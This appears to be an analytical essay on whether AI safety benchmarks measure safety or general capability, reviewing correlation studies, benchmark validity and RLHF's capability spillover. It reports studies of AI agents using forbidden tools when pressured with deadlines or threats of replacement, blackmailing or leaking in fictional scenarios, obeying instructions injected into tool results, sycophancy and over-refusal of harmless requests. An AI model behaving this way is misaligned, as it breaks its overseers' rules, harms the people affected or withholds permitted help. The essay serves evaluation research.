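In this invented example, each model has the same confidence in all its answers.

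| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A model that always reports 100% confidence can have a much better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated model if it answers more questions correctly.

Across the chat models, the Brier score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For vision models on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error, though they accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

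The contrast between RMS calibration error and the Brier score is less clear on other datasets. Ren and colleagues write that the results did not change significantly, but on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, above their own threshold for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after they adjusted the models' confidence with temperature tuning, a standard technique. The correlation for the Brier score was 99.2% both before and after the adjustment, so the case against using it to compare models holds.

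### A strong negative correlation is also dependence

A benchmark can be closely tied to capability even if it is useless for safetywashing. The WMDP questions test knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Ren and colleagues reversed the score so that knowing less counts as safer. The reversed biosecurity score has a −87.5% correlation with general capability. Without the reversal, the correlation would be 87.5%, almost the same as for QuALITY, a reading benchmark.

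Ren and colleagues rightly call weaponisation benchmarks "not prone to safetywashing", because a company can't improve its WMDP score just by training a more capable model. They interpret a negative correlation as a sign that safety gets worse as models improve, and the post recommends working on such problems because greater capability won't solve them. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but whether safety and capability are separate depends on the strength of the correlation, whatever its sign. Only four of the 13 benchmarks in the results table have correlations within 40 points of zero.

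A negative correlation can also arise because weak models are not capable enough to do harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. A benchmark that scores GPT-2 higher for this reason measures a real difference in risk, but not how carefully the developers made each model safe.

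Safety methods can change the relationship between safety and capability scores. Unlearning, for example, tries to remove dangerous knowledge without affecting a model's other abilities. If it works, a capable model can get a good safety score on WMDP, despite the strong correlation among models without unlearning. That correlation does not show whether developers could separate safety from capability if they tried.

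### Developers who invest in both

shash42, a commenter on the post, objected that more capable models may score better on safety because their developers also did more safety work. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers can draw on more safety research. The correlation would then reflect the history of AI development more than the nature of the benchmark.

Suppose three developers each release two models. The first developer's models rank lowest in capability, and both score 20 on a safety test. The second developer's models rank in the middle and both score 50, and the third's rank highest and both score 80. Each developer's more capable model is no safer than its other model. Across all six models, however, the correlation between capability rank and safety score is 0.96, entirely because the richer developers spent more on safety.

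In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show an intrinsic or causal connection, and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks a study includes. An earlier draft of the paper put more emphasis on classes of models trained with the same techniques. adamk added that the method makes most sense within one class, or even one family, of models.

Ren and colleagues' appendix allows a partial test. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Most safety training happens at that later stage, so differences in spending on it should matter much less among base models.

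| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| GPQA | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| BBQ (ambiguous) | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | −31.6% | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |

The five highest correlations among chat models are also high among base models, so investment in safety training can't explain most of them. It may explain part of the increase of 11 to 15 points from base to chat models for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench.

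The jailbreak figures support the other half of the objection, that safety work can change a correlation. More capable base models tended to produce much more harmful output under attack, but this link was far weaker among chat models, most of which had probably learned to refuse some requests. The correlations for two of the bias benchmarks had opposite signs in the two groups, which suggests that these low correlations are unstable.

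Successful safety research could also raise a safety benchmark's correlation with capability. If every developer adopted a method that made large models more honest but did little for small ones, honesty would start to rise with capability. adamk thinks this would be ideal, because every safety property would then improve as models became more capable. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a benchmark measured only capability from the start or that safety researchers have solved part of the problem.

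This makes it hard to use the correlations to decide what to work on. The post argues that safety researchers should leave highly correlated properties to capabilities researchers, since those problems will shrink as models improve. That is reasonable if the benchmark measures the property people care about, a condition Ren and colleagues state. The argument is less convincing if the correlation exists only because safety researchers keep working on the problem.

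### Redundant benchmarks and the research behind them

Ren and colleagues make their strongest claims about scalable oversight. They say GPQA and QuALITY add little to a general measure of ability because scores on both closely track capability. They then argue that many oversight methods that rely on these benchmarks tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement". The first claim follows from their data, but the second doesn't, because oversight researchers use the same questions to measure something else.

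GPQA suits oversight experiments because a supervisor from another field can't easily tell whether an AI system's answer is right. Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with full access to the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. In a typical experiment, stronger models advise a weaker judge, and researchers measure how often the judge then chooses the right answer.

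In one example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports GPQA results for GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers.

| What the judge saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 24.6% |
| The question and each adviser's separate answer | 60.9% |
| A debate between the advisers | 63.9% |
| The advisers working through their disagreement | 67.5% |

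Every row uses the same models, so the differences come from how the advisers interacted. GPQA ranks models by general ability, but this does not affect the comparison, because the researchers use the questions to compare procedures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that the validity of a score depends on its use.

Most of the improvement came from seeing the advisers' answers, and debate added only three points to the result with separate answers. Claude Sonnet 4 alone got 60.3%. In another comparison, with the smaller Gemma-3-4B as judge, accuracy fell from 56.8% with separate answers to 44.3% after a debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls the unaided judge a weak baseline because any help from a stronger model gives the judge more information.

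Other oversight studies similarly try to isolate the effect of the procedure. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares judges with and without advice and tracks how the results change as the gap in ability grows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) keeps the debaters the same and measures each judge's accuracy before and after the debate, which helps separate the judges' prior knowledge from what they learned in the debate.

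Ren and colleagues anticipate the reply that researchers can hold the model constant. They accept that this is common in some areas, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, but consider such norms too weak to rely on. Early research on how image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually moved to metrics without that control. Ren and colleagues expect similar pressure to drop such controls on any popular safety benchmark that a more capable model can beat, and the BBQ case shows the worry is realistic.

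They also observe that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for work on improving models' mathematical ability. This is a better argument than the correlation because it concerns what researchers do. Better supervision could plausibly make models both safer and more capable, and testing this would require measuring a method's effect on safety and capability scores.

The finding that around half of the benchmarks track capability also doesn't show that half of safety research does. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability, which falls under transparency, accounts for 28% of the safety papers in the conference tracker.

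### Low correlations and bad benchmarks

Ren and colleagues state that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. For example, a test that gave models random scores would have a correlation of about zero, but it would not measure safety.

Random error lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that reflects real differences between models. The formula assumes that the capabilities score itself has almost no random error. If a safety property has a true correlation of 0.80 with capability, but only a quarter of the variation in its benchmark is real, the observed correlation is 0.80 × √0.25 = 0.40. A poor enough test of a capability could therefore look like a separate safety measure.

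Researchers can check whether different benchmarks for the same safety property agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found less agreement among safety benchmarks than among capability benchmarks, though it cautions that this may be because many safety concepts have several dimensions.

The scoring rule can also produce a low correlation. When models answered TruthfulQA in their own words and were scored only on truthfulness, the correlation with capability scores was 32.8%. Under that rule, a model can avoid saying anything false by answering "I have no comment". When Ren and colleagues also scored whether the answers were informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%. Whether truthfulness appears separate from capability therefore depends on how the answers are scored.

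Correlations also don't show how much the scores vary. If scores on a safety test rose steadily from 70.0 for the weakest model to 70.9 for the strongest, the rank correlation would be 100%, but the difference would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting the variation between models alongside the correlation. adamk agreed that this was a more natural way to make the point, since a safety method that added ten points to such a test would be easy to distinguish from any gain due to capability.

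A benchmark can have low noise and a low correlation with capability scores and still be a poor measure of harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that their designers had specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They note that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it causes.

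## Later tests of what safety benchmarks measure

The 2024 correlations compare each safety benchmark with general capability, so they don't show whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. If two tests of refusal rank models in unrelated orders, they can't both measure a general tendency to refuse, whatever their correlations with capability. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 checked whether safety benchmarks agree on newer models, and some tested agents instead of question answering. Their results suggest that safety can be largely separate from capability without being a single property.

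### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if its results agree less with those of tests of different concepts. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the standard way to check both. Tests can also agree just because they share a method, so their design measures several concepts, each with the same set of methods.

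Suppose researchers measure honesty and refusal, each with a multiple-choice test and a free-response test. These invented correlations show two things they might find.

| Pair of tests | If the tests capture the concepts | If they mostly capture the format |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty in both formats | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Honesty and refusal, both multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Honesty by multiple choice, refusal by free response | 0.15 | 0.15 |

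In the right-hand case, someone with only the two multiple-choice tests would conclude that honesty and refusal are almost the same thing.

Psychologists usually compare a new test with an already validated one. AI has few validated benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared whole groups of benchmarks with each other.

### What 56 benchmarks have in common

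Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which the ranking depended on how well models followed the answer format. One of the latter four required one-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

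Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between pairs for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

They also looked at single answers on the 37 benchmarks that score each item as right or wrong. They used a standard model from educational testing,

p(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

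where θ is the AI model's level on some underlying trait and b is the difficulty of the item. If θ is one point above b, the chance of a right answer is 73%. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then tested both versions on answers they had held back. The table gives the gain in AUC, here the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one. A gain near zero means that one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

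| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark have as much in common as two capability benchmarks do. This fits the 2024 result for ETHICS, a moral knowledge test that is also in this sample.

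The rank correlations give weaker support for a general link with capability. Ignoring signs, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other safety concepts, but by an average of only 0.04. Ethics and privacy also have only two benchmarks each, so the agreement within each group is a single correlation.

Privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability. The unsafe-behaviour group includes tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge, which also had strong negative correlations in 2024. But results on the weapons test, WMDP, now depend on refusals as well as knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of its 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A capable model that refuses questions can therefore have the same accuracy as a weak one.

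### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Over-refusal is clearly distinct from capability. Scores on the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench correlated more strongly with scores on other over-refusal tests than with scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, by at least 0.52 on average. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores for refusing harmful requests had a correlation of −0.42 with scores for answering harmless ones.

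The gain of 0.062 in the table could mean that refusal and over-refusal involve two different traits, or that they are opposite ends of one trait. A single θ in this formula can't represent two benchmarks that move in opposite directions, so opposite ends of one trait could also produce a large gain if neither benchmark's scores were reversed. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capability, but describe no such reversal for refusal and over-refusal.

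*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also supports that reading. The study collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed the 134 with complete scores. Two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with a hard version of OR-Bench, and all three belonged to one factor, which the study calls refusal strictness. Since tests with a similar purpose can agree very well, some of the disagreement among refusal tests in the larger study may come from grouping tests with different purposes under one broad label.

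Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two factors besides refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65 with it. The three factors together explained 77% of the variation between models. A single factor explained 47% and fitted the data badly. The results don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three, but they are good evidence against there being only one. A developer could raise an average of these benchmarks by making a model refuse more of everything.

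Averaging scores from different safety tests can also hide opposing correlations. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a combined score from nine safety tests with a benchmark that generates new harmful requests, and found a rank correlation of −0.04. The refusal tests in the combined score correlated positively with the new benchmark, but the content-moderation tests correlated negatively. Models that refused nearly everything scored badly on the moderation tests because they produced little text to flag.

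### Format, concept and general ability

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) notes that most critiques of safety benchmarks have neglected the format of the answers. Desai and colleagues tested its influence on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a score format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

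That last result is less striking than it looks, because format and concept overlap heavily in this sample. Language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the large coefficient for grading by a language model may partly reflect the difference between refusal and capability.

The bias benchmarks provide cleaner evidence. Scores for racial and gender bias from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, and the average correlations differed by 0.72. A general tendency to stereotype could make a model's race and gender scores agree, but it should also make scores from different benchmarks agree.

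One of these benchmarks, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning when researchers score it by accuracy. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Part of this gap probably comes from the BBQ questions that do contain the answer, which behaved like a reading test in 2024. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from the study's collection that developers reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

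Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the influence of general ability from these comparisons. The usual correction for two tests x and y and a measure of general ability g is

adjusted correlation = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²) × (1 − r_yg²))

where each r is the correlation between two of the three. If two safety tests correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.70 with general ability, the adjusted correlation is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 0.02. Nearly all their agreement came from ability. But if they have no correlation with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and −0.50 with ability, the adjusted figure is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. The correction could therefore weaken the agreement between some safety benchmarks and reveal agreement between others.

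The main results hold for newer models. Desai and colleagues repeated nine of their tests separately on models from before and after October 2024, and eight gave the same result in both groups. The ninth result was in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear. However, all their benchmarks consist of single prompts and answers, so they provide little evidence about agents.

### Agents that judge and agents that act

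Wang and colleagues, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The study covered up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, but only 18 had results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and five on AgentDojo.

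The benchmarks ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. Earlier, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found no agreement. Across 12 models and four benchmarks, Kendall's W was 0.10, whereas identical rankings would give 1 and random rankings would average 0.25.

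Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks. An initial result from seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. This was not strong evidence, because with seven models the rank correlation between unrelated tests has a standard deviation of 1/√6, or about 0.41. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

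Another correlation with capability similarly largely disappeared when more models were included. The share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognises as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with the knowledge test MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. The correlation also depends on which score is used. R-Judge's headline score, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "unsafe" label), had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. F1 is also a poor measure of judgement here. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

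#### No sign of a common factor

Wang and colleagues looked for a common factor in the three safety scores and two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. They used Horn's parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than random data usually would. No factor passed when they based it on rankings. The largest explained 40.8% of the variation in the five measures, and the threshold was about 43.6%. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

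This result is more a lack of evidence for a common safety factor than evidence that none exists. It was close, and with ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations, the largest factor explained 48.7% of the variance, equivalent to about 2.44 measures, which would pass the same threshold. But that factor would be hard to interpret as general safety, because it grouped R-Judge and InjecAgent with the knowledge tests and put AgentHarm on the opposite side. Wang and colleagues therefore do not infer a common safety factor from the 18 models.

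Two tests of the same narrow concept did converge. Across 19 models, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance, after adjustment for knowledge. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but the tests ought to agree because both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests.

#### Capability and behaviour

The audit also compared models' scores on MMLU and GPQA with how they behaved in three other tests.

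| Behaviour | Correlation with knowledge | In a larger set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Models that know more tend to do better at tasks, but knowledge has no stable relation to the two kinds of safe behaviour. The changes in the last column could be due to chance. The differences among capable models are more informative. In the upper part of the knowledge range, some models avoided blackmail and leaks in every decision, while another did so in only 1%. General knowledge can't explain such a large difference between models that know about equally much, although the two tests may not measure other abilities that matter to agents.

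### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a model would do separately from what it can do. In each task, an agent has two tools for the job, one permitted and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure, such as a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. The score is the share of tasks in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. Both tools are simple to use, so a model's ability should have little effect on its score.

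The 12 models averaged 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models said in over 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed, so a test of whether they knew the rule would have shown almost no difference between them.

The correlation between models' safety and their rating on LMArena, the user-voted ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena, was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from the inclination to misbehave. The figure is weak support for such a broad claim, because with 12 models a 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. Users' votes are also a rough measure of ability, as their moderate correlation with the capabilities score in 2024 suggests. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the correlation, which is between ratings and safety in the text but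 between ratings and misbehaviour in a caption.

OpenAI's o3 misbehaved less than the smaller o3-mini (10.5% against 33.2%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved more than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% against 68.0%). Misbehaviour also depends on wording. The rate for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warnings stayed the same.

### What carries over from 2024

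The best-supported conclusion from 2024 is that a model's scores on tests of safety knowledge tend to correlate with its general ability. This holds for ETHICS and BBQ accuracy on newer models, and R-Judge's F1 scores suggest that it also holds for knowledge about agents. It matters because, in *PropensityBench*, models that all knew the rule broke it at very different rates. The later studies therefore strengthen Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between knowledge and behaviour.

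The finding that around half of safety benchmarks have scores that correlate with capability comes from a particular collection, in which many tests consisted of questions with right answers. A collection with more tests of agents or over-refusal would give a different share. The later studies do not provide a new figure, because most tests of agents cover too few models to measure a correlation precisely.

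Some tests of behaviour do correlate with capability. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 conversations covering 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to sabotage. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single component explained 60.2% of the variation. Among the 19 models rated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, that component correlated with the rating at 0.72. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.88, but it excludes the correlation of 0.10 for *PropensityBench*.

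This study provides the most direct evidence against treating safety as many separate things, but its factors are unstable because it has fewer models than behaviours. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that the behaviours may correlate because developers train for all of them at once. The link with capability could likewise come from developers investing in both safety and capability, as could the 2024 correlations.

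The studies' methods could explain the rest of the conflict. One language model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every conversation in Petrova and Burden's study, so any bias in its scoring would affect the results for all 37 behaviours. Its overall scores agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.84), but it agreed poorly with them about which specific faults a model had shown. *PropensityBench* has a similar pattern. The models that misbehaved most in biosecurity were mostly the same ones that misbehaved most in cybersecurity, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the published scores for 11 of the 12 models. Sehwag and colleagues stress that models' weaknesses differ between domains, and the levels do differ.

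Studies that use one method therefore tend to find that different measures of safety correlate, and studies that combine benchmarks with different methods tend to find that they don't. Either models have a general tendency to behave safely and differences in method hide it, or a shared method creates the appearance of one. Campbell and Fiske's design could be used to test which explanation is right. Researchers would measure honesty, refusal and obedience to rules, each by conversation, agent task and multiple choice, on the same large set of models. None of these studies has applied this design to safety as a whole.

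For now, researchers need to ask separately for each safety property whether it improves with capability. Better reasoning may improve a model's moral knowledge but do little for its resistance to pressure, and the balance between refusal and over-refusal may still depend on the developer's choices. Safety methods also need to be judged on each property separately. If a new training technique raises a model's HarmBench score, researchers need to know whether it also made the model refuse harmless requests and whether the model's general ability changed, because a single safety score could rise in all of these cases.

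## Tracing capability gains back to safety papers

Benchmark correlations can't show whether a particular piece of safety research made later models more capable. A capability spillover is an improvement in general capability that results from work done or presented as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a capabilities externality. RLHF is the best-documented case, but estimates of the size of its spillover differ widely.

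Overlap in topics or people doesn't measure spillover. John Schulman, for example, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and was the first author of a 2017 paper on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. He also co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with PPO to follow instructions. A co-authorship network would show that one person worked on both safety and capabilities, but not whether anything in the 2016 paper made the 2022 model better. The network would also miss cases where a company adopts a safety method from people its staff have never worked with.

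Measuring a spillover means finding out whether later work used the safety result, how much the result improved the system, and how soon someone else would have found it anyway.

### Who used the method

A paper may cite a method that it uses, compares itself with, criticises or just mentions. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), states that its method follows two earlier papers, which had applied RLHF to summarising text and continuing it in a given style. It also uses PPO, and it cites work on human feedback in translation and dialogue as an influence and papers on toxic language as background. A citation count gives all of these the same weight, but only the citations of the two RLHF papers and PPO are clear evidence of use.

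Sorting citations by context takes a lot of reading. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers that cite four well-known alignment papers, three of them on RLHF. They kept 94 (16%), partly by discarding papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and also limited the sample because they had little time for annotation. The 16% doesn't measure how many papers used RLHF, because Smart and colleagues wanted papers about human values. They would have had no reason to keep one that used RLHF to build a better coding assistant, which a study of spillover would need to include.

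Main-path analysis traces how an idea travelled through many papers. It lists the citation chains from the oldest papers to the newest and counts how many chains pass through each link. The links with the highest counts form the main path. Suppose an instruction-following paper cites one safety paper and one translation paper, neither of which cites anything in the collection, and 40 later papers cite the instruction-following paper. Each of its links to those two older papers is then in 40 chains. If the only other paper that cites the translation paper is a dialogue paper, which three later papers cite, the link between them is in three chains, so the main path runs through the instruction-following paper.

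But the safety paper and the translation paper tie at 40, even if the instruction-following paper took its whole training method from one and mentioned the other in only half a sentence. Main-path analysis is therefore much more useful for tracing spillover if researchers first remove citations that are only mentions.

Neither technique measures the size of a gain. To measure it, researchers need to run the same safety and capability tests on a model before and after applying the method. The two versions must otherwise be identical. If the second was also trained on newer data, some of the improvement may come from the data.

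### From a safety agenda to standard practice

RLHF has an unusually clear history. *Concrete Problems* set out a technical agenda for safety in 2016, and several of the people who wrote it worked at OpenAI soon afterwards. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) cites *Concrete Problems*. The 2017 paper describes training simulated robots and Atari players on people's judgements of their behaviour. It showed that this could be cheap, putting 5,000 judgements at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

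Paul Christiano, who led much of this work, gave an account in 2023 of what happened next. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up on summarising text made the method look ready for use in products, and some of the team began that work. Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort, which produced InstructGPT in March 2022.

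InstructGPT began as GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Ouyang and colleagues, most of them on OpenAI's alignment team, trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
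3. The first model practised on about 31,000 prompts, and PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model trained this way, in November 2022, and ChatGPT a few days later. The path from a safety agenda to a commercial product is well documented here, because the same company and some of the same people worked on both, and they stated explicitly which method they followed.

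The wider spread of RLHF is harder to measure. A 2026 genealogy of AI safety research counted arXiv papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms for RLHF and related methods.

| Year | Matching papers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 |
| 2022 | 43 |
| 2023 | 275 |
| 2024 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 1,777 |

The count rose 71-fold in four years, while the number of papers accepted at the three conferences in the 2026 tracker rose only 2.6-fold, so general growth in AI research explains little of the increase. The sharpest increase came in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that most researchers took up RLHF because of ChatGPT rather than the 2017 paper.

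These numbers are a rough proxy for use. The keyword search counts papers that only mention RLHF and misses early papers that described the technique in other words, so the 2021 figure is probably too low. The search terms also cover direct preference optimisation, a later technique that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Some people use "RLHF" only for training against a reward model, while others use it for any reinforcement learning from human ratings. Most importantly for spillover, the count doesn't separate papers that use RLHF to reduce harm from those that use it to improve performance.

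### What RLHF did to the model

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on both kinds of test. The models have the same architecture and differ only in InstructGPT's additional training on human data, so the comparison is close to a before-and-after test of that training.

| Test | Result for InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Contractors' preference, largest models | Preferred 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt |
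| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | About twice as many |
| Made-up information in tasks based on a given text | 21%, down from 41% |
| Toxic output when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Two tests of social bias | No significant improvement |
| Some tests of reading, common sense and translation | Lower scores |

Contractors preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call the losses in the last row an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the third step.

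RLHF therefore made GPT-3 much more useful without making it better at most standard tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put this in terms of computing power. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as

C′ / C

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what it would take to train a model that does equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique is worth as much as five times the training compute. For InstructGPT they estimate a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on three benchmarks (TruthfulQA and two tests of summarising), and nothing on many others. The extra training took only about 0.3% of GPT-3's original compute.

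The figure of 3,900 is poorly supported. Davidson and colleagues multiplied a gain of over 30 from imitating the contractors' answers by a gain of over 130 from RLHF. But the largest GPT-3 was only about 130 times the size of the smallest in the comparison, so nobody had trained a model anywhere near large enough to check the product. They also call the measure overly optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to do well in this kind of comparison. The lower bound of 130 on three benchmarks is better supported, because the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on them. It is still high for their survey, in which most techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20.

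Whether RLHF had a large spillover thus depends partly on whether following instructions is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika think training on users' preferences often amounts to making models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. InstructGPT's flat or falling scores on standard tests count against that, at least for the 2022 version. A model can still become far more valuable without gaining knowledge or reasoning ability, and the debate over RLHF's net effect has mostly been about that value.

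### Did RLHF speed up AI?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended this research against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. They worried that RLHF made AI systems profitable, drew in investment and so brought dangerous systems closer.

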